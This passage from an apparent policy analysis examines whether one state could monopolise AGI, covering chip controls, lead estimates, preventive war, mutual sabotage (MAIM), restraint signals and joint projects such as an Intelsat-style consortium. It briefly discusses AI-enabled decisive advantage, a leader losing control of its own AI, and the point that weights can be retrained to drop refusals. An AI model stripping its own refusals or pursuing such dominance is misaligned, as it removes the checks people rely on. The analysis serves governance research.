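A monopolist also has to notice a rival project early enough to react. At present, the largest projects are easy to see. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing and about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

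An intelligence agency with better images and human sources could learn more than this. But satellite images show buildings, cooling and power lines, not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, or whether someone has found a better algorithm. Partners in a joint project could inspect each other's sites, but an excluded rival has little reason to let inspectors in.

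### Inducements and threats

Where denial is not enough, a monopolist could try to persuade other states not to build AGI by offering them chips, cheap use of its own AGI, a share of the income or protection against their enemies. Such offers are most likely to persuade states that could not have built AGI soon anyway. They also help to keep the chip controls in place, because the Netherlands and Taiwan lose sales whenever they refuse a Chinese customer and will want something in return. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

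Threats range from trade sanctions to sabotage and military attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Threats of force are less credible against a state that already has nuclear weapons, as China now does. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, so a monopolist relying on it would have to keep repeating it, risking war each time. Rivals can also use the same methods against the monopolist's data centres.

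### How far ahead is the leader?

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so the gap between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the American lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

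Most other estimates are longer. Barry measures hacking skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI does the same for the British government. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The analyst Dan Wang judges American and Chinese labs overall in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
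| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad index, best Chinese open-weight model | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks, open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills, open and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills, best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | American and Chinese labs overall | 6–9 months |

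AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it narrowed while the United States was still restricting chips. But all estimates based on public models could be too low. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A monopolist would also have good reason to keep its best model private.

The reported slowdown at Moonshot would widen the gap, but not enormously. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. If every new Kimi also started 64 days behind, and no other Chinese lab released a better model in between, a release every six months would mean an average lag of about five months. With a release every twelve months, the average would be about eight months and the maximum about fourteen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models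 may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar range, with a possible gap of up to nine months.

An eight-month lead, though valuable in an ordinary market, is enough for the single-actor route only if the leader can reach AGI, make it safe and use it to stop everyone else within that time.

### Why exclusion gets harder with time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold drop each year.

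Suppose that training an AGI takes 10²⁷ operations today and that the requirement falls threefold every year. After five years it will have fallen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, to about 4 × 10²⁴. The table shows the hardware this would require, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
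|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 50 megawatts |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.9 megawatts |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 5 or 6 | 8 kilowatts |

On these assumptions, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could complete the first run twice in 90 days, if Huawei could link them all and keep them as busy as Nvidia's. After five years, the same run would fit in an ordinary server building that no satellite analyst would pick out. After ten, it would need a handful of chips that were already old in 2026, or fewer if the chips were newer.

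The November rule has the same problem. A customer just below the limit of 760 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is 1% of what the task requires today, but in a little over four years the same number of operations would be enough for the whole task.

A threshold that has to work indefinitely must therefore keep falling. To block the same AGI, a regulator would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year, and each cut would cover more universities, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with AGI. The regulator could instead restrict research on better algorithms, which means policing what people think about and publish. Or the monopolist could treat the controls as temporary and use the time to build an AGI that can enforce the monopoly, like the "AI Leviathan" that Katzke and Bullock describe. The last option is the most coherent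 version of the single-actor route, but it brings back the race against time, since the monopolist must finish before the controls fail.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving. After five years, the task would need about 2 × 10²³ operations at the fast end and 5 × 10²⁵ at the slow end, or about 200 times as many. The estimate also comes from tests of how well models predict text, and the compute needed for AGI may fall at a different rate. There must be some minimum amount of compute that better methods can't reduce. Progress might also slow if the leader kept its methods secret and everyone else lacked the compute to test new ideas. These possibilities could give a monopolist more years, but they don't make a fixed threshold permanently safe.

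The same arithmetic converts a lead in compute into a lead in time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1. If the compute needed for a task falls threefold a year, a country with a ninth of the compute can do the same task two years later. If that country's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Bogaart and colleagues find worldwide additions have been growing, the delay shrinks to about 13 months. The gaps in the table of current estimates are even shorter. Distillation, rented chips and shared methods probably explain part of the difference. Another part is that American compute is spread over several companies. If five labs split it equally and China pooled all of its own, each American lab's advantage would be only 1.8 to 1, which is an argument for merging the domestic projects first.

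Parrack also gives a reason the lead could grow more valuable. Once AI can do research, the country with nine times as much compute can run far more AI researchers. The leader might then pull further ahead even as followers pass the levels it has left behind, which would help it stay dominant. But if a follower reaches AGI two years late, exclusion has still failed unless the leader has used those two years to make the follower harmless.

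### The nuclear precedent

The United States tried to keep its atomic monopoly of 1945–49. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most nuclear information even to Britain, America's wartime partner, and the two countries bought up foreign uranium to keep it from others. In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet prospectors had found uranium in Eastern Europe and at home. Secrecy and control of materials had both failed against a determined great power, even though the United States started with a lead of years. Its lead in AI is a matter of months.

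The later non-proliferation regime did much better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire the bomb and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. American alliances also helped, because countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine do today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

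This success is little evidence that a monopoly can last, since the treaty let all five recognised powers keep their weapons. It mostly restrained states that were weaker or had a powerful ally. The single-actor route would require China to accept a rival's monopoly, which the Soviet Union refused to do after 1945, while Chinese labs are less than a year behind.

The materials differ too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, and chips are in one way easier to control, because many countries have uranium but only one company makes the best lithography machines for producing chips. But a bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material, for which inspectors work with figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Better engineering has not cut these amounts threefold every year, as it has with compute needs. The nearest nuclear parallel is the gas centrifuge,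 which made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and which Pakistan developed from stolen designs. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can also be copied without limit. Inspectors can tell the fuel of most power stations from bomb material by measuring how enriched it is, but they have no comparable measurement for AI chips, because the chips that could train an AGI are the same ones that run a chatbot.

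## How would the excluded powers respond?

A state that expects to be permanently at a rival's mercy has a reason to act before the rival succeeds. International relations scholars call a war fought for this reason a preventive war. If only one actor is allowed to build AGI, every excluded power could face the choice of whether to act first, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

The argument that they would act has four premises:

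- AGI, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it, could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.
- Rivals will see this coming.
- They cannot trust the owner to leave them alone.
- They can still stop or delay the project.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probabilities in a similar scenario, in which the United States leads and China decides whether to interfere. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but even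 a much lower chance of that last outcome would be a serious drawback of the single-actor route.

### Would AGI bring dominance?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the pace of weapons development than on any particular weapon, since a state with far better AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them.

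Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could escape retaliation by destroying a rival's whole arsenal in one strike, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences that stop whatever is left. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let one power disarm its rivals.

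Winter-Levy and Lalwani are doubtful, and submarines are their strongest example. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the defender could jam sensors, play recorded submarine noise as a decoy or keep its boats in guarded home waters. The attacker also has almost no room for error, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even if the attacker had an independent 99% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, at least one would survive almost 10% of the time. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises their view that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's in 2025, such a strike would leave 30.

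*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula that shows how much the appeal of a first strike depends on its odds of success. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Leaving out the attacker's losses from the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)*D*/π. The prize must exceed *D* when π is 50%, but only about a nineteenth of *D* when π is 95%. If *D* is the loss of several cities, even a nineteenth of it is a great deal, but AI could make a first strike more tempting without making it perfect.

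Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that a forthcoming paper by Coates finds a decisive advantage unlikely because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI brings dominance. If capability rises by degrees, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so dominance would depend on the size of the lead. Rivals can shrink a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. A fast intelligence explosion might widen the lead faster than rivals could shrink it, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own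 AI, in which case no state would dominate.

The sceptics' case is strongest if progress is gradual, since countermeasures take time to build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani grant that a very fast takeoff could create periods of vulnerability. But the single-actor route has a problem whether or not nuclear retaliation still works. If it does, the monopolist cannot safely force a nuclear power to give up AGI. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what Washington can make Moscow do. If retaliation stops working, the monopolist could enforce its monopoly, but its rivals would have a very strong reason to attack before they lose the ability to retaliate.

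### Would rivals see it coming, and could they stop it?

Rivals act on what they believe, so a war could start over an advantage that would never have materialised. Keeping the project in private hands might not reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects fairly well, because the labs' security is not good enough to keep it out. But influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. They might watch closely and still misjudge what they see, or a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might surprise them.

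Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't grasp what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can win. The first two look unlikely to last, given the size of the data centres and how openly AI companies discuss their aims. The third requires a close race, which export controls are meant to prevent. The better those controls work, the less a rival can count on catching up, and the more attractive sabotage becomes.

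Excluded powers could sabotage an AGI project in several ways. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from launching cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, to assassinating researchers and carrying out conventional missile strikes, to detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would burn out electronics across the country.

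Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and China would have to expect fierce retaliation if it fired missiles at data centres on American soil. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might still accept the risk that a limited attack would escalate rather than face permanent insecurity. Experts' estimates of the risk of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, at the low end. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage seem much more plausible than missile strikes, because states already do both.

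### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can create stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state knows this, none should make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is roughly the default situation already, and want states to make it more orderly.

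The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, states would tell each other in advance what would trigger each step. They would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and would gradually let others verify what they are doing.

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in that it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on threatening retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that it therefore works even if those running the project never learn who stopped it. If *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is right that the first state to control an AGI would dominate completely, other states would have to act early because they could not retaliate afterward.

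MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, compares MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Such schemes assume that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it before anyone has built a system smarter than humans. MAIM also requires the leader to believe the threats and to care more about avoiding a war than winning.

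Critics doubt several of these requirements. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. A leader could add computing power gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter. Their example is that the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak support, since a rival has many other reasons to leave the grid alone.

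Abecassis also warns that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. If they are wrong, states following MAIM would have to draw the line much earlier and threaten sabotage over AI that is not yet dangerous.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a harder objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, a state that carries on still has a 10% chance of winning, while one that gives up has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would justify stronger measures. But then the real deterrent is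 the stronger measures that would follow sabotage, which could include war.

Rehman and colleagues fear that a state might attack on faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that MAIM at least adds communication and inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, leaving missiles as the only threat. They also doubt that MAIM can last, because saboteurs will run out of obvious targets once training no longer needs large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to provide some years of delay, during which states could build a more verifiable arrangement.

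If MAIM works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, no country could take the single-actor route. China or Russia would stop an American project, and the United States would stop a Chinese one. They warn that even a multinational project modelled on CERN would invite sabotage if it aimed at a monopoly. Including China might not prevent this, because Russia has a weak AI industry and even less chance of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

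### Can the leader promise restraint?

All of this assumes that rivals cannot trust the winner. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to earn that trust. They call it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" when it could trample its rivals but chooses not to. They argue that restraint would be in America's own interest if it prevented a war that would be terrible even if America won.

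A promise of restraint runs into two problems. The power shift problem is that the promise has to bind a future United States far stronger than today's. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt now, but might be trivial to a country whose AI had multiplied its economy. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Today's leaders may be sincere, but others will replace them, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change even those who stay.

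We can use Patell and Guest's model to work out when a pledge fails. Suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides, a preventive war is worth −20 to each, and being trampled is worth −100 to the rival. A restrained leader gains nothing from trampling the rival, while an aggressive one gains 100. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive. The leader publicly promises not to trample anyone, and would lose 40 in reputation by breaking that promise.

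An aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise and lose 40 as a penalty, so it would make the promise and then break it. A restrained leader would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. If the rival waits, it has a 30% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 30. It would lose only 20 in a war, so it attacks. Both sides end up with −20, although even an aggressive leader would have preferred peace at 0. The promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, here 100.

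The damage to a state's reputation from breaking such a promise is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest therefore compare promises of this kind, which they call tying hands, with three other costly signals.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
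|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | The gain may exceed the penalty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | An aggressive leader will pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | An aggressive leader will pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

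(The base is the textbook example for a threat. A state that wanted to show restraint would have to spend the money on something less menacing.)

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does. In the example, an aggressive leader would pay up to 120 to be left alone, since it would save the 20 that war costs and go on to win 100 by trampling. A restrained leader would pay no more than 20, so any payment large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one.

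Reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate a rival, the host could destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to seize them first, but it would then have to strike the rival and the host at once. The United States would also have to place more chips there as AI made it richer. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

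### Taking the option away

A leader could go further and make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or AI that refuses to, whoever gives the order. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would have nothing to fear, but four difficulties stand in the way:

- Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably.
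- The rival would have to check every known system and also rule out secret ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals, so one inspection would not be enough.
- An AI that invents only civilian technology may still produce something with military uses.
- An AI that obeys the guarantee might help to build a successor that does not.

The first would be a problem even for a completely sincere government. The second creates a conflict with the single-actor route, because inspections thorough enough to reassure China could also teach it how to build the same system.

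Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no breakthrough. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Any such law would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run first strike might meet neither condition. These measures could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that decisive weapons were close.

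None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might be. Whether they work depends heavily on how sure the rival is that it faces domination. In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled, because it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the leader has to convince it that the chance of abuse is below 20%. Now suppose the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the leader will get it. The overall chance that the leader gains the advantage is then 30%, so the rival can hold back even if it thinks the leader would be 65% likely to abuse it.

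This is why Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard when dominance is certain and more feasible when it is in doubt. War is also less attractive than the example suggests if it might fail. If an attack had a 50% chance of stopping the project, the rival would attack only if its chance of being trampled were above 40%.

Doubt of that kind is little help to a determined monopolist, which plans to make its advantage certain. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up eventually needs reassurance only until then. A monopolist cannot offer rivals that prospect, because it intends to keep them from catching up. It would also have to promise to respect their sovereignty while reserving the right to shut down their AI projects, by force if necessary. The Chinese or Russian government might see such a shutdown as a violation of its sovereignty.

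### Sharing the benefits with outsiders

A leader can also make waiting more attractive by offering outsiders part of what AGI produces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits broadly and jointly deny essential inputs to states that stay out.

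In the example above, suppose the rival receives a share worth *b* if it waits and the leader leaves it alone. The highest chance of being trampled that it will accept then rises from 20/100 to (20 + *b*)/(100 + *b*). A share worth 20 raises the limit from 20% to 33%, and a share worth 50 raises it to 47%. These shares help, but even a generous one will not keep the rival from attacking if it thinks trampling is more likely than not. Governments also tend to value their own survival far above extra income, so the share counts for less.

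The offer has the same weakness as a promise of restraint, because a leader that no longer fears its rivals can stop providing the benefits. It could deliver them before it has a decisive advantage, but some would strengthen the rival. Chips and access to the best models would help China build its own AGI. Medicines and cheaper energy would be safer to give, and Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that also benefit adversaries, such as eradicating diseases.

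Sharing the AGI's benefits is therefore most likely to satisfy states that worry about being left poor. A nuclear power that worries about being conquered would want a say in how the AGI is used. If the leader agreed to that, it would no longer be following the single-actor route.

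## How could several parties build one system together?

A rival that wants a say in how AGI is used needs a vote, a veto or some physical control over the computers. Proposals for joint projects differ in how much of this they offer, who may join, who owns the result, who does the research and where the computers are located. The biggest difference is in what happens to outside projects, because a joint project that has competitors is still racing against them.

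### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed the purest version, in which a single laboratory would have the sole right to train AI using more than 10²⁴ operations. A treaty open to every country would create the laboratory, perhaps with the United States and China as sponsors. Members would outlaw training runs above the limit anywhere else, make cloud companies enforce it, and deny advanced chips to states that stayed out or cheated. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

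The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in compartmentalized teams, accept monitoring of their private lives and promise not to do similar work after they left. They would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as the best models of 2023, and would build something more capable only if that worked. Members would share the results, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country.

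Open membership is hard to combine with tight secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban but allow only a few vetted people to do the research. Most members would therefore give up their own projects in return for benefits from a laboratory whose work they could not see. Hausenloy and colleagues offer no voting rule to make up for this, and they set aside whether governments would agree. They also cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, although Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design. *Taking control* (2023) adopts their consortium as the world's only AGI project, with researchers from many countries working on how to control powerful AI.

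Many people call a joint laboratory a "CERN for AI". CERN's member states pool their money for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and each has one vote in its council. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) finds one feature worth copying, which is that CERN built ever larger machines one at a time, so its members could judge each before paying for the next. The comparison is otherwise poor, because CERN publishes its results and the Higgs boson has no military use, whereas an AGI project's results would be well worth stealing. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

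### A partnership of allies

Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries pay different amounts for different levels of access and the United States stays in charge. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partners would start with one pilot project and invest more if it went well. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard. Members would either use the finished model remotely or receive its weights through licensed companies, much as an enrichment plant ships reactor fuel to power stations.

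Belfield considers giving each state a veto, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contributions. All three could produce gridlock or let the allies outvote the United States, so he expects the United States to consult its allies and then decide. The allies' influence would come from the threat to leave, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply equipment that the project needs. That threat would be strongest at the start, because once the data centres had their chips, an ally that left could slow the next generation of AI but not the current one.

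Belfield ranks the allied project against a national and a private one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security, and the private one on feasibility. These are judgements, and several assume that allies would have more influence than Belfield expects them to get. For example, Belfield argues that rivals would fear a surprise attack less, because an American president would find it hard to hide the planning from every partner. But partners with no vote, and with every data centre on American soil, could do little to stop an attack even if they found out about it.

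### What Intelsat was

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on an older example, the satellite organisation Intelsat. The United States had the technology and money to build a worldwide network alone, but it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in their contest for influence in developing countries. Congress set up a company, COMSAT, in 1962, and in 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested money, earned a return and had free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to do the engineering.

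Votes depended on each member's expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra support required fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

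Intelsat worked as a way to build a system quickly. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, but did not keep it. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic and regional satellites followed, then fibre-optic cables, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

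Intelsat was a success because its rival, Intersputnik, stayed small and endangered nobody. A second AGI project might cause a catastrophe even if it were small. Intelsat's early monopoly also owed much to weak competition. European governments considered threatening to build their own network but realised they lacked the technology, whereas China has the technology to build advanced AI.

### Intelsat for AGI

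The philosopher William MacAskill applied this model to AGI in a plan that Forethought published in January 2026, as part of a line of research that Forethought does not currently intend to continue. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to chip production. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope of making it easier for China to join.

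The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise run. It would speed up AI at first to gain a lead long enough to let it slow down at the dangerous stages. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would also hold kill switches and separate parts of the encrypted weights, so that the United States could not simply take over. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research.

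Forethought's core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let Washington run the project day to day. Nine kinds of decision count as major, including which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to its values, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the treaty. The list does not include when to start a training run. A two-thirds vote would set a general policy on scaling up safely, but the United States could choose the pace within that policy. Forethought leaves open whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it, which matters because an intelligence explosion would happen there.

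### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, with exceptions:

| Holder | Equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can, companies and individuals cannot |

Suppose first that majorities are measured against all the equity, so an unused vote counts against a proposal. An ordinary decision needs more than 50%, which the United States has on its own. It can also block any proposal, because everyone else together has only 48%.

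For a major decision, the United States needs two-thirds (66.7%), which is 14.7 points more than it has. If only the founders vote, those points must come from the other eight founders, who have 15 in total. If the eight hold equal shares of about 1.9% each, all of them must agree, because the total without one of them is 65.1%. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs 14.7 of the other 48 points, or about 31%. In the early Intelsat it needed 12.5 of the other 39.9 points, also about 31%.

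Now suppose that only votes cast count. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 out of 67, well over two-thirds, and reaches the threshold by itself. It also does so whenever less than 78% of the equity carries votes, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. That would happen, for instance, if companies bought the entire 23%.

Forethought closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, whatever shares they hold. The United States would therefore need five partners, so the support of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not be enough. Any four founders could block a decision. But Forethought's draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If negotiators adopted that text and counted only votes cast, the other founders could lose their veto.

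Countries that join later have much less protection. The founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds, and everyone else holds 33%. The founders, voting together, could outvote the rest even if China bought the whole 23% and every country with free shares voted with it.

The American veto also covers enforcement, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could block any punishment. This is one reason the plan needs physical safeguards such as kill switches.

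### Who gets the benefits?

A country outside the project is "in good standing" if it has neither attacked a member nor trained a model above the limit without permission. It receives free shares, paid access to selected models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members also earn profits in proportion to their investment and may buy advanced chips. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

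The free shares matter far more to poor countries than to great powers. Forethought would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the profits. If AGI made profits of $10 trillion a year, China would get about $90 billion and the United States $5.2 trillion. Malawi would get about $4 billion, roughly a third the size of its economy today.

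If the Chinese government feared domination, it would be unlikely to change course for $90 billion a year. It could buy more shares, but as a later buyer it would not gain a veto. The founders could also vote together to declare China no longer in good standing and stop the payments.

### Shares instead of a treaty

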